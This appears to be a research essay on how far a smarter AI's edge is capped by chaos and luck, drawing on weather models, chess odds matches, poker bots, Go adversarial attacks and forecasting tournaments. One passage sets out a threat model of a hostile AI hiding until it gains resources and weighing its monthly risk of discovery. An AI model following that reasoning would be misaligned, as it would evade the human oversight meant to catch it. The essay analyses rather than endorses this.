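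An upright broomstick is a simpler example of the same difference, although it is unstable rather than chaotic. It's hard to predict which way the stick will fall when left alone, but most people can learn to balance it on an open hand, because each small movement of the hand corrects the last error before it grows.

AI Impacts says that a controller of a chaotic system must be able to make changes of the same kind as the disturbances that the system amplifies, and must make them faster than the errors grow. If errors double every day and the controller corrects them every day, it only needs to forecast one day ahead, however long the control lasts. Chaos can also help the controller, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect later. Weather is partly controllable in this way, for instance by seeding clouds, although the controller would have to adjust the seeding daily.

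This is a serious objection to any argument that an agent must be weak simply because the system it acts on is unpredictable. But steering requires fresh observations and repeated action, so an agent that steers well may succeed because it has better access to the system, not because it reasons better from the same evidence. If the agent loses contact, the system drifts off course again. An opponent can also observe and push back, and one that does so faster may cancel a clever intervention without understanding it.

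Some systems are also impossible for any human or AI to control fully. AI Impacts argues that complete control of a human brain would require inputs more than once a second, some of them delivered inside the brain with microscopic precision. That makes total control of a person implausible, but it offers little protection against ordinary persuasion, which only has to make some choices more likely.

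### Returns that shrink with the horizon

Barak and Edelman apply a similar argument to long-term strategy. They claim that better information processing brings diminishing returns as the horizon lengthens, and they illustrate this with a sketched curve. In the sketch, events further ahead are at first more uncertain and harder to predict well, so extra skill and data are valuable. At some point the system becomes unpredictable, the error levels off, and even the most sophisticated forecaster can do no better than a simple rule of thumb.

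Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, advises forecasters to avoid "clocklike" questions, which simple rules can answer, and "cloud-like" ones, which even sophisticated methods cannot answer. Effort helps most in a "Goldilocks zone" of difficulty between them. Barak and Edelman cite this advice, and they expect AI to have its main advantage in such a zone, where the horizon is not too long.

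As evidence from human work, they cite the cognitive scores that Swedish men received in army entrance examinations:

| Occupation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 |
| Economists | 7.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 |
| Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees | 6.7 |
| Parliamentarians | 6.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 |

Barak and Edelman think the last three occupations involve longer horizons. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on raw information processing, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores.

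This is weak evidence for a ceiling. AI Impacts points out that the same pattern would appear if leaders needed some other quality, such as charisma, and few people had both. The scores also cover only the human range, and they show who gets a job, which may differ from who would do it best.

AI Impacts also makes two corrections to the curve. The first is that calendar time is the wrong measure of a horizon, because the horizon depends on λ, the rate at which errors grow, and this rate varies greatly between systems. Chaos can make a network of neurons unpredictable in under a second, but it probably doesn't prevent forecasts of the slow movement of rock inside the Earth for at least 100,000 years. A ten-year plan may therefore depend on some facts that are easy to predict and others that nobody can know.

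Finding a good rule of thumb, and knowing when to use it, may itself take a lot of skill. The benefit of each further increase in intelligence shrinks in a chaotic system. AI Impacts therefore accepts that the difference between an AI and a person may be smaller than expected, but sees no reason to think it is close to zero.

A low ceiling on prediction also does not protect the weaker side in a contest, because the stronger side only needs to predict better than its opponent. Suppose one grain trader can foresee frost 11 days ahead and another can foresee it 10 days ahead. Neither knows anything useful about the twelfth day, but when a frost is 11 days away, the first trader can buy before the price rises. The ceiling limits how often such opportunities arise and how much each is worth, but the second trader is still at a disadvantage when they do.

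### The weather as a test

#### Better forecasts from the same starting data

Weather forecasting allows an unusually fair test of these claims. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics-based system and a machine-learning system side by side. It estimates the current state of the atmosphere by combining an earlier short-term forecast with about 60 million observations from satellites, aircraft, ships, buoys and ground stations, and feeds the result to the machine-learning system every six hours. Both systems also produce ensembles, which are sets of about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, and ECMWF gives both systems the same set of starting states.

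When the AI ensemble entered service, ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, including surface temperature. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the AI system's errors are 5 to 15% lower for most variables at ranges of up to 15 days. For rain and snow, this gives up to one extra day of warning. The AI system also predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones substantially better, but tends to underestimate their strength.

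The horizon formula suggests why a reduction in error of this size adds so little time. If errors double every three days, cutting them by 5% gains about 5 hours, and cutting them by 15% gains about 17. The advantage is modest but real, and the AI system achieved it over what a leading scientific institution had spent decades developing.

The two systems had different background knowledge, since the physics-based system applies known laws while the AI system learned from past weather. The AI system is also not better at everything. The physics-based system works on a finer grid (9 km against 31 km) and remains indispensable for local detail. Because a weather model has no general reasoning ability, the comparison shows how much room for improvement there was, but not that a general AI would have found the same improvements.

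In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for the improvement. AI weather models typically learn from about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Reanalysis leaves out the smallest and fastest processes. The researchers argue that AI models learn the average effect of these processes on large weather patterns without reproducing the rapid error growth those processes cause.

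One test used a simplified mathematical system with 8 slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. Neural networks trained on complete data behaved more like the real system than networks that had seen only the slow variables at longer intervals, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model with four versions, showed a similar pattern. The version that forecasts in one-day steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that uses one-hour steps did so for only 2.0 days.

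These results support Heninger and Johnson's concession that patterns may persist despite the chaos. They are also a reason not to declare a limit on prediction too soon. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that forecasting weather from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed a forecaster who looks for a close match in past weather, but neural networks needed only decades of records.

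#### Is two weeks really the limit?

Meteorologists have long put the limit of detailed weather forecasting at about two weeks. The figure goes back to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. Later experiments with better models raised the limit only slightly, to about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge this limit with GraphCast, another AI weather model. They ran a forecast from each of 732 starting times in 2020, compared it with the actual weather, calculated how to change the starting state to improve the fit, and repeated the process many times. At ten days, the adjusted starting states reduced the squared error by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 longer runs, the forecasts remained useful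 by a common standard for 27.5 days and kept detectable skill for 33.

The procedure chose the starting state using the weather that followed, so it was not a forecast in the usual sense. Its changes to that state were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere, so the measurements are compatible with many starting states. A few of these lead to the right weather a month later, but a forecaster on the day has no obvious way to tell which.

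Another result gives some indication of how much a better reasoner might gain without seeing the future. Vonich and Hakim averaged all their corrections and added that average to every starting state, which reduced the error by only 1 to 2% over 30 days. A forecaster could learn this kind of systematic correction from experience. A better method might predict more of the individual corrections, but those to temperature and wind changed almost completely within a few days, so most of them probably depended on details of the moment.

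Part of the improvement also came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. If the adjustments had only made the starting states more accurate, the two models should have improved by more similar amounts, although Pangu-Weather could use only some of the adjusted data.

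A follow-up makes the 30-day claim look weaker. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted the model for each forecast instead of the starting state. Over ten days, this cut the error by 76%, almost as much as adjusting the starting state (79%). Adjusting both cut it by only 80%. If the two adjustments had repaired separate faults, doing both should have helped much more. It seems either one can compensate for most of the same error, whatever its true source.

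Vonich and Hakim then used Pangu-Weather as a check, accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models. The new starting states reduced GraphCast's average error in a standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns by 31%, compared with 79% without the check. Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14% to 21%. Changes that help both models are more likely to be true corrections, although the models could share the same mistakes. Vonich and Hakim now say their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result is uncertain because of overfitting to the chance details of each case.

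AI weather models lack the rapid growth of tiny errors that is supposed to cause the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim suggest that this growth may matter little for large weather patterns in the real atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace its absence from the models to gaps in the training data. If they are right, the models' behaviour is poor evidence about the limit.

Nobody has yet turned better reasoning into a large practical advantage in forecasting weather more than two weeks ahead. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine leading AI models for a year of simulated weather and found that many became unstable, drifted from realistic conditions or stopped reproducing the seasons. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes a model that makes a long-range forecast in a single step instead of many. Its developers trained it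 on more than 10,000 years of weather simulated by another AI model, and its skill was comparable to that of ECMWF's existing long-range system. ECMWF still describes forecasting average conditions several weeks ahead as very challenging.

Weather forecasting has so far fit Barak and Edelman's curve quite well. AI has gained a clear edge at ranges from days to two weeks, but little beyond that. The curve can move, however. Heninger and Johnson wrote in 2023 that simulations become useless after about ten days, and ECMWF now measures the AI system's advantage out to fifteen days.

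### Human lives as a test

No known equations describe people's lives, so nobody can calculate how far ahead they can be predicted. Researchers can only give many forecasters the same data and see how well the best of them do. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues did this in the Fragile Families Challenge, which they describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020).

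The data came from a long-running study of American children and their families. For 4,242 families, the organisers released almost 13,000 variables collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. They saw the outcomes for half of the families and could use any method. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

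One hundred and sixty teams submitted predictions, many of them from machine-learning models. The organisers scored the predictions by how much they reduced the squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. The best predictions scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, but only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

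They were also only slightly better than a simple baseline, a standard statistical formula with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it. The thousands of other variables and the more complex methods added little.

One reading is that the teams came close to the best predictions these data allow. Their methods differed widely, but the size of the error depended much more on the family than on the method. If better reasoning could extract much more from these data, one might expect at least one of the 160 teams to have predicted clearly more accurately than the rest.

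But the teams may also have shared a handicap. They had about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables, which makes overfitting easy. Most methods treated the variables as columns of numbers. A reasoner with broad knowledge of schools, housing and family life might know in advance which combinations of variables matter, and so need fewer examples. The contest took place in 2017, before general-purpose language models could have supplied such knowledge.

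Even if no method could predict the outcomes better from these data, better predictions might be possible with more information. The survey was extensive, but it could not cover everything that matters to a family, and six years passed between the last data and the outcomes. An AI with the same data would lack the same information. An AI that could interview the family again when the child was fourteen might do much better, but so might a human who did the same.

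## From an edge in each round to a chance of winning

When the evidence leaves much of the outcome open, an AI can have only a small edge on any one question. That edge may leave the two sides nearly even overall or make the AI almost certain to win, depending mostly on how often they compete and how much each can lose and still keep competing. For example, a gambler who bets on heads with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 tosses.

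### Adding up many rounds

Let μ be the edge per round, and let σ be the spread, meaning the standard deviation of the difference between the two sides from one round to the next. After n independent rounds, the expected lead is nμ. The spread of the total lead is only σ√n, because good and bad luck partly cancel. The expected lead therefore grows faster than the luck, and for large n

P(ahead after n rounds) ≈ Φ(μ√n/σ).

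Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. It is 50% at x = 0, about 84% at x = 1 and about 98% at x = 2.

In the earlier example of a 70% forecast against a 60% forecast, the AI gains 0.07 if the event happens and loses 0.13 if it does not. The standard deviation is about 0.092, nine times the average edge of 0.01. The table gives the exact chance that the AI has the better total score.

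| Independent events | Chance that the AI leads |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 400 | 98% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% |

The chance falls at first because the AI leads after ten events only if at least seven of them happen. For 100 events the formula gives 86%, which is slightly higher than the exact figure because the formula counts a tie as half a win. If the edge halves and the spread stays the same, the AI needs four times as many events to reach the same chance of leading.

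A reliable lead can also be tiny. Suppose the AI forecasts 61% instead of 70%. It then leads after 100 events about 98% of the time, because it needs only 61 of them to happen rather than 66. But its expected lead is only 0.19 points, compared with 1 point if it forecasts 70%. A contest that rewards whoever is ahead therefore favours forecasts close to the opponent's, even if they are less accurate.

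### Rounds that share their luck

The formula assumes that luck in one round is independent of luck in the next, which is often false. For example, a hundred forecasts of company bankruptcies all depend partly on whether there is a recession, so a forecaster who misjudges the recession will get many of them wrong.

If every pair of rounds has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total lead is nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) instead of nσ². The n rounds then count as only

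n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 100 rounds count as about nine. By the formula, the AI in the example would then be ahead about 63% of the time instead of 86%. This is a rough figure, since totals with a lot of shared luck may not follow a bell curve.

More rounds of the same kind would hardly help, because the count never exceeds 1/ρ, which is ten here. An AI that places a thousand bets a day on the same movement in interest rates gets far fewer than a thousand independent chances to show its skill. It would do better to spread its bets over unrelated questions, if it can find enough where it has an edge.

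### What a rating gap means

Chess players measure differences in strength with the Elo system, which gives each player a number. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

with a win worth 1 and a draw worth one half.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
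| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

The formula is a version of the Bradley-Terry model, in which a player of strength a beats a player of strength b with probability a/(a + b). Each additional 400 Elo points multiplies a player's strength by ten.

A rating gap gives a player's expected score in a single game, not the chance of winning a match. A player with a 100-point advantage has an expected score of 64% per game but, if there are no draws, wins a 25-game match more than nine times in ten.

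Treating the gap as constant requires several assumptions. Two players rated 2800 and 2600 must have the same odds as two rated 1200 and 1000. If Anna's odds against Boris are ten to one, and Boris's odds against Clara are ten to one, Anna's odds against Clara must be a hundred to one. No player can have a style that Clara is particularly good at playing against. The time limit and the starting position must also stay the same.

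The formula becomes unreliable when the gap is very large. titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, puts his own rating at about 1100 and the chess engine Stockfish 14's at about 3549. The formula gives him one chance in 1.3 million. He thinks the true chance is much lower, roughly his chance of stumbling on a bug in the program. No one has played enough games across such a gap to check.

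### Unequal resources and the size of the stakes

In these calculations a player can lose any number of rounds and carry on. In practice, firms run out of money and armies run out of soldiers. A classic problem in probability, the gambler's ruin, takes this into account. Two players hold N units between them. In each round, one wins a unit from the other, and they continue until one of them has everything. If the better player wins each round with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p, and starts with i units, that player's chance of taking everything is

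(1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N).

Suppose the better player wins 55% of the rounds and the two players have 100 units between them. If the better player starts with 10 units, they win everything about 87% of the time, even though the opponent starts with nine times as much. If they start with one unit, the chance is only about 18%. Most of the danger comes early. With one unit, the better player has a 45% chance of going broke in the first round, but once they reach 20 units, they win about 98% of the time.

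For a player with one unit, extra resources can help more than extra skill. Improving from a 55% to a 70% chance of winning each round, a very large gain, raises the chance of taking everything from 18% to 57%. Four extra units, with skill still at 55%, would raise it to 63%.

The result also depends on how much the players stake in each round. In the table, the better player always starts with 10 of the 100 units and has a 55% chance of winning each round, and only the stake changes.

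| Stake per round | Better player takes everything |
|---|---|
| Half a unit | 98% |
| 1 unit | 87% |
| 2 units | 63% |
| 5 units | 34% |
| 10 units | 21% |
| All that the poorer player has left | 14% |

If neither player had an edge, the figure would be 10% in every row. The better player therefore wants many small bets, and the richer but weaker player wants a few large ones. Whoever can set the stakes has an advantage that may outweigh a modest difference in skill. A new company with money for only one product has to bet everything on it, however well it judges the market, while a trader with the same amount can divide it among hundreds of positions.

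Smaller stakes make the game longer. At one unit per round, the game in this example lasts about 770 rounds on average. That gives an opponent time to notice a steady loss and stop playing, find allies or insist on different terms. The model does not include these responses or any learning by either side.

#### A single decisive contest

At the other extreme, everything depends on one round, and a player with a 55% chance wins 55% of the time. If a conflict between an AI and human institutions took this form, a small edge would help very little. But a conflict that happens only once may still contain many rounds. A war, for example, involves thousands of decisions about supplies, positions and timing, and an edge in each could add up to a high chance of winning. That chance is lower if the same luck affects many of the decisions. If they all rest on the same mistaken belief about the enemy,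 they may count as only a few rounds.

The better reasoner may also be able to choose when the contest starts. A comment on titotal's essay objects that a hostile AI would not reveal itself at its weakest moment, and that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence. An AI that waited until it had more resources would be like the gambler who starts with 20 units instead of one.

Waiting has risks too, because every month in hiding is another round that the AI must win. If the chance of discovery were 1% a month, the AI would have only about a 70% chance of staying hidden for three years. A sufficiently capable AI might make the monthly risk much smaller, but nobody knows by how much, and the people looking for it might also get better at finding it.

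### Luck and hidden information in games

Chess has no dice, and both players see the whole board. Some luck remains, since a player may choose a good move for a bad reason, but it is small compared with the difference in skill between an engine and a person. We can think of a game as about 40 rounds, one for each move. If the edge per move were 0.4 times the spread, the better player would win over 99% of games. If it were 0.1 times the spread, the better player would win about 74%. Real moves are not independent, because one blunder can decide the game, but the calculation suggests that modest advantages on each move can add up to near-certain victory.

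This did not take an especially strong program. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* describes a match between a grandmaster and an early version of Leela, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself. Tang won one game, drew six and lost 37, scoring 4 points out of 44. Leela's score of 91% corresponds to a rating gap of 400 Elo points.

In poker, by contrast, the players can't see one another's cards, and a beginner with good cards often beats an expert. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe Libratus, a program that defeated four leading professionals in the two-player game in 2017. Over 120,000 hands, Libratus won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the scale of the stakes), with a statistical significance of 99.98%.

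That significance implies a lead of about 3.5 standard deviations over the whole match. If we take the measured margin as the true edge, the edge per hand was only about a hundredth of the spread. The repetition formula then gives these chances that Libratus is ahead:

| Hands played | Chance that Libratus is ahead |
|---|---|
| 100 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 85% |
| 120,000 | over 99.9% |

Someone who watched Libratus for an evening would have had trouble telling whether it was better than the professionals. It would have needed to play about 17,000 hands to have a 91% chance of being ahead.

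Two years later, the same researchers extended the result to six players. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* describes their program, Pluribus, as stronger than top professionals. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker, facing five at a time. In a separate test, two well-known professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* gives Pluribus's margin in the 10,000-hand match as 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

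This margin is about a third of Libratus's. If the luck per hand were the same, Pluribus would have needed more than a million hands to show with equal confidence that it was better than its opponents. Its match was only a twelfth as long as Libratus's, so the result is less certain, even after the researchers corrected for the luck of the cards.

Both programs beat professionals despite the hidden information. This can also fairly be called a contest on equal information, at least over many hands, because both sides see only their own cards and have the same chance of good ones. A weaker player can win a short session through luck, but not a long match.

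Repetition helps only a player who already has an edge. In tic-tac-toe, an AI has no edge over anyone who has learned the game, so playing more rounds won't help it.

### Chess with missing pieces

Strong chess players sometimes make a game fairer by starting without one of their pieces, which is called giving odds. This lets us measure how much material cancels an advantage in skill when both players have the same information.

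titotal played Stockfish at several handicaps.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | Won 9 games out of 10 |
| Two bishops | Won 2 games out of 4 |
| Rook | Drew once after about 20 losses, and first won about 30 games later |
| Knight | Lost every game |

When the engine played without its queen, he tried to avoid large mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual piece values, he started with 39 points against 30. If both sides lose their bishops and knights, that becomes 27 against 18, which is a proportionally larger advantage and leaves the engine fewer ways to set traps.

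titotal concludes that some differences in resources are too great for any intelligence to overcome. He applies this to the claim that people could not expect to win against a much smarter AI. If they discovered a hostile AI early, they might have the equivalent of several extra queens, since the AI would still depend on them for electricity and computers. He also says that the experiment tells us very little about how large the advantage would have to be. The real world has secrets, betrayal, new technology and many more possible strategies, all of which he expects to favour the more intelligent side.

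A more specific weakness of the experiment is that Stockfish looks for the best move against an opponent who will reply correctly. When it starts without a queen, every move loses against such an opponent, so this approach gives it little guidance. A human master in the same position would set traps and avoid exchanges. A comment on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* suggests that this limitation explains titotal's results, and adds that engines which expect their opponents to play like strong but fallible humans do extremely well.

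#### Engines built to play at a disadvantage

The developers of Leela have since built such engines. A comment in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* says that they trained Leela's odds versions against networks that imitate human players. Results in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) suggest that this made a large difference. In March 2024, an ordinary version of Leela that started without a knight scored 30% against the grandmaster David Navara, with two wins, two draws and six losses. In December, a specialised version scored 68% against Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, with six wins, seven draws and one loss.

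Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an even more one-sided match at the same handicap. The new version won 14 of 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and lost two. Each player had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. In three earlier matches with grandmasters, the engine Komodo Dragon had won only three of 21 games.

The human's thinking time matters a great deal. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes a report by grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who works on the odds project. Benjamin had an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela took only a second or two. Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew five. With only 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move, Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost to the same engine by 8.5 to 0.5.

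Larger handicaps have not always made fast games even. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, another of the world's best players, lost 14–2 when Leela played without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it played without a rook. He drew a match in which Leela had no queen, but those games were even faster.

The most careful test at a slow pace took place in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes in-person games against humans, with prize money and precautions against cheating. Leela started 31 of the games without a rook. In these, the humans had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, and Leela again moved quickly. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. The players' average rating was 2166, well above that of most club players. No human won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some lost with 92%.

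Leela usually won by complicating the position and gradually reducing its disadvantage. One serious mistake by the human then made the game close, and further small errors decided it. Small edges accumulated, as the repetition formula describes, but Leela first had to overcome a large disadvantage.

From these games, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that Leela without a rook would be evenly matched in a slow match against a player rated about 2400, the level of an International Master, the title below grandmaster. Without a knight, it would be evenly matched against a player rated about 2600. If Leela with all its pieces is about as strong as Stockfish, giving up a rook cancels a rating gap of about 1,100 points. The Elo formula converts that gap to odds of more than 500 to 1, although the formula is unreliable for gaps that large.

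The newest results come from a challenge with an even larger handicap, in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), by Leela Chess Zero, reports that only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest fast players, had a winning score in games of 3 minutes plus 1 second per move. He won by 20 to 14 after losing more than he won on his first day. The next best participant, an International Master, scored 25 to 32. Xiong said that many earlier games against Leela without a queen had helped him. His improvement shows that a human's disadvantage can shrink with practice against the same opponent.

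The online results probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start to win regularly stop playing or choose a harder setting, while those who lose keep trying. Many also copy Leela's fast pace, even though they have time to think. The tournament in Jerusalem avoided most of these problems, but many of the players were children or young adults who may have been stronger than their official ratings.

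titotal's general claim survives these matches, since some handicaps remain too large. But his experiment put the threshold in the wrong place. He won nine games out of ten against Stockfish without a queen at a rating of about 1100. Against Leela without a queen, a person needs to be close to the level of an International Master just to break even in fast games. The short clock accounts for part of this difference, and an engine designed for the task accounts for much of the rest.

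The value of extra material also depends on the player's skill. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near International Master level, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. By analogy, an institution with far more money and equipment than an AI would benefit from them only as far as it could use them competently.

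These numbers shouldn't be applied to other conflicts. In chess, a player can't recruit the opponent's pieces, build a new queen, or switch off an engine by capturing its power supply. Leela also learned a lot about human mistakes from the games it trained on, so part of its advantage is background knowledge about its opponents. In a new kind of contest, an AI would have no such record to learn from at first.

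### Opponents who look for weaknesses

Leela's odds versions win because they exploit typical human mistakes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used the same idea against an AI in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained programs solely to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. One of them won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to be stronger than any human. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

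These programs are not good at Go, and amateurs can beat them. The programs beat KataGo by leading it into a kind of position it misjudges, where it makes serious blunders that a person would avoid. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several of the best Go programs without help from a computer.

KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the program that beats KataGo. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because a player who almost always beats another must have the higher rating.

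An average win rate doesn't show where the losses come from. Suppose a program loses 1% of its games. Opponents can't exploit those losses if they are scattered bad luck. But if they all come from one kind of position that ordinary opponents rarely reach, someone who learns how to reach it can win most of the time. The repetition formula then gives the wrong answer, because it assumes that the next hundred rounds will resemble the last hundred, and this opponent reaches the losing position far more often than earlier opponents did.

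More computation during the game helped KataGo only in part. When it considered 10 million positions per move, the specialised program still won 72% of the time. Nor was the weakness easy to repair. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- extra training on examples of the positions that KataGo misjudged;
- nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve;
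- a new program with a different type of neural network.

The first two defenses largely protected the program against the attacks it had trained on, but none of the three withstood new attackers that the researchers trained. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* reports that these attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games. It also quotes KataGo's creator, David Wu, who calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases.

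The attackers' work was easier in these experiments because they could consult a copy of KataGo's network as often as they liked during training, and because KataGo did not learn from its defeats. People would find it harder to search for weaknesses in an AI that its owner keeps secret or that changes its methods after a loss. An attack may also fail the first few times, which matters little in Go but could be fatal in a high-stakes contest.

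The results are also a few years old and concern programs that only play Go. A general AI system might notice that an opponent was behaving strangely and become more careful. But KataGo's advantage over humans was enormous, its opponents could only place stones or pass, and the weakness was simple enough for amateurs to understand. Tseng and colleagues chose Go because they expected it to be one of the easier settings for making an AI robust.

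## AI and human forecasters on the same questions

Forecasting tournaments measure an AI's advantage over humans on questions where the evidence leaves the outcome largely uncertain. The forecasting platform Metaculus gives people and AI systems identical questions at the same time. Its benchmark, FutureEval, has three parts: a leaderboard of AI models that all receive the same prompt, tournaments in which developers enter forecasting bots, and human baselines (Metaculus, 2026). The strongest baseline comes from the Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their record on the site.

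### Ten professionals against ten bots

The Spring 2026 season ran from January to April, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions as a team. Metaculus formed the opposing team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, because choosing them on the shared questions would have favoured bots that got lucky there. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

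The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last hour and a half of that period and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

The score for each question is

100 · ln(b/h),

where b is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened, and h is the probability that the Pros gave to it. A negative score means that the Pros did better. This is a difference between two logarithmic scores, so the irreducible uncertainty cancels. If the evidence supports 70%, a team that says 70% gains an average of 2.2 points per question on a team that says 60%.

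| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, relative to the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 0.3% lower |

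The last column converts the average score into a ratio of probabilities. The interval for Summer 2026 comes from a calculation given below. After the first four seasons, Metaculus saw no clear trend in the bots' performance. By the next comparison, in Spring 2026, the gap had almost disappeared. Most of the best bots that season used versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 model that had not existed in Q2 2025.

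In Spring 2026, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the averages were almost equal. The bots were behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02), and ahead on numeric questions (3.47). Metaculus warns that these samples are too small for firm conclusions.

#### What a difference of 0.26 points can show

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the Pros' lead of 0.26 points. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time.

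The p-value also shows how precise the measurement was. On a bell curve, 0.935 corresponds to a result 0.082 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is

0.26/0.082 ≈ 3.2 points.

This can be checked against the change Wilson also reports between Spring and Summer. The bots' score improved by 0.99 points, with a p-value of 0.784, which implies a standard error of about 3.6 points for the change. The Spring interval implies a standard error of 1.8 points for Spring, which leaves √(3.6² − 1.8²), or about 3.1 points, for Summer.

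Suppose one team really is better by one point per question. That is roughly what a team loses if it says 63% when the evidence supports 70%. A measured lead of one point is significant at the usual level only if the standard error is no more than 1/1.96, or 0.51 points. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the tournament would need

(3.2/0.51)² ≈ 39

times as many questions. If the Summer season had about 100 shared questions, as the Spring season did, this means about 4,000 questions, or more than ten years of tournaments at three seasons a year. Even then, the test would detect a true lead of one point only about half the time. With the smaller spread of the Spring season, about 13 times as many questions would be enough.

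The Summer result therefore makes a lead of much more than six points unlikely for either side, but it does not establish which team is better. The small change since Spring also does not show that the bots have stopped improving, because a true gain of several points could easily go undetected between two seasons of this size.

#### Individuals and teams

The individual results are less favourable to AI. In Spring, nine of the ten Pros scored higher than every bot. In Summer, according to Wilson, four Pros did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Individual rankings depend more on luck than the team comparison does, but combining forecasts seems consistently to help the bots more than the Pros. One likely reason is that the Pros had already read one another's forecasts, so they shared more of their errors. Different developers built the bots, so the bots' errors may have cancelled out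 more often.

Combining forecasts only helps if the individual forecasters are good. The combined forecasts of the ten best bots in the Summer season almost matched the Pros, but the combined forecasts of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

### A tournament that a bot won

In September 2026, a bot won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to people and AI systems. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that it was the first AI to win, and that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Humans took the first two places in the previous Cup. While the 2026 tournament was under way, Astral Codex Ten reported that forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15% chance of winning it.

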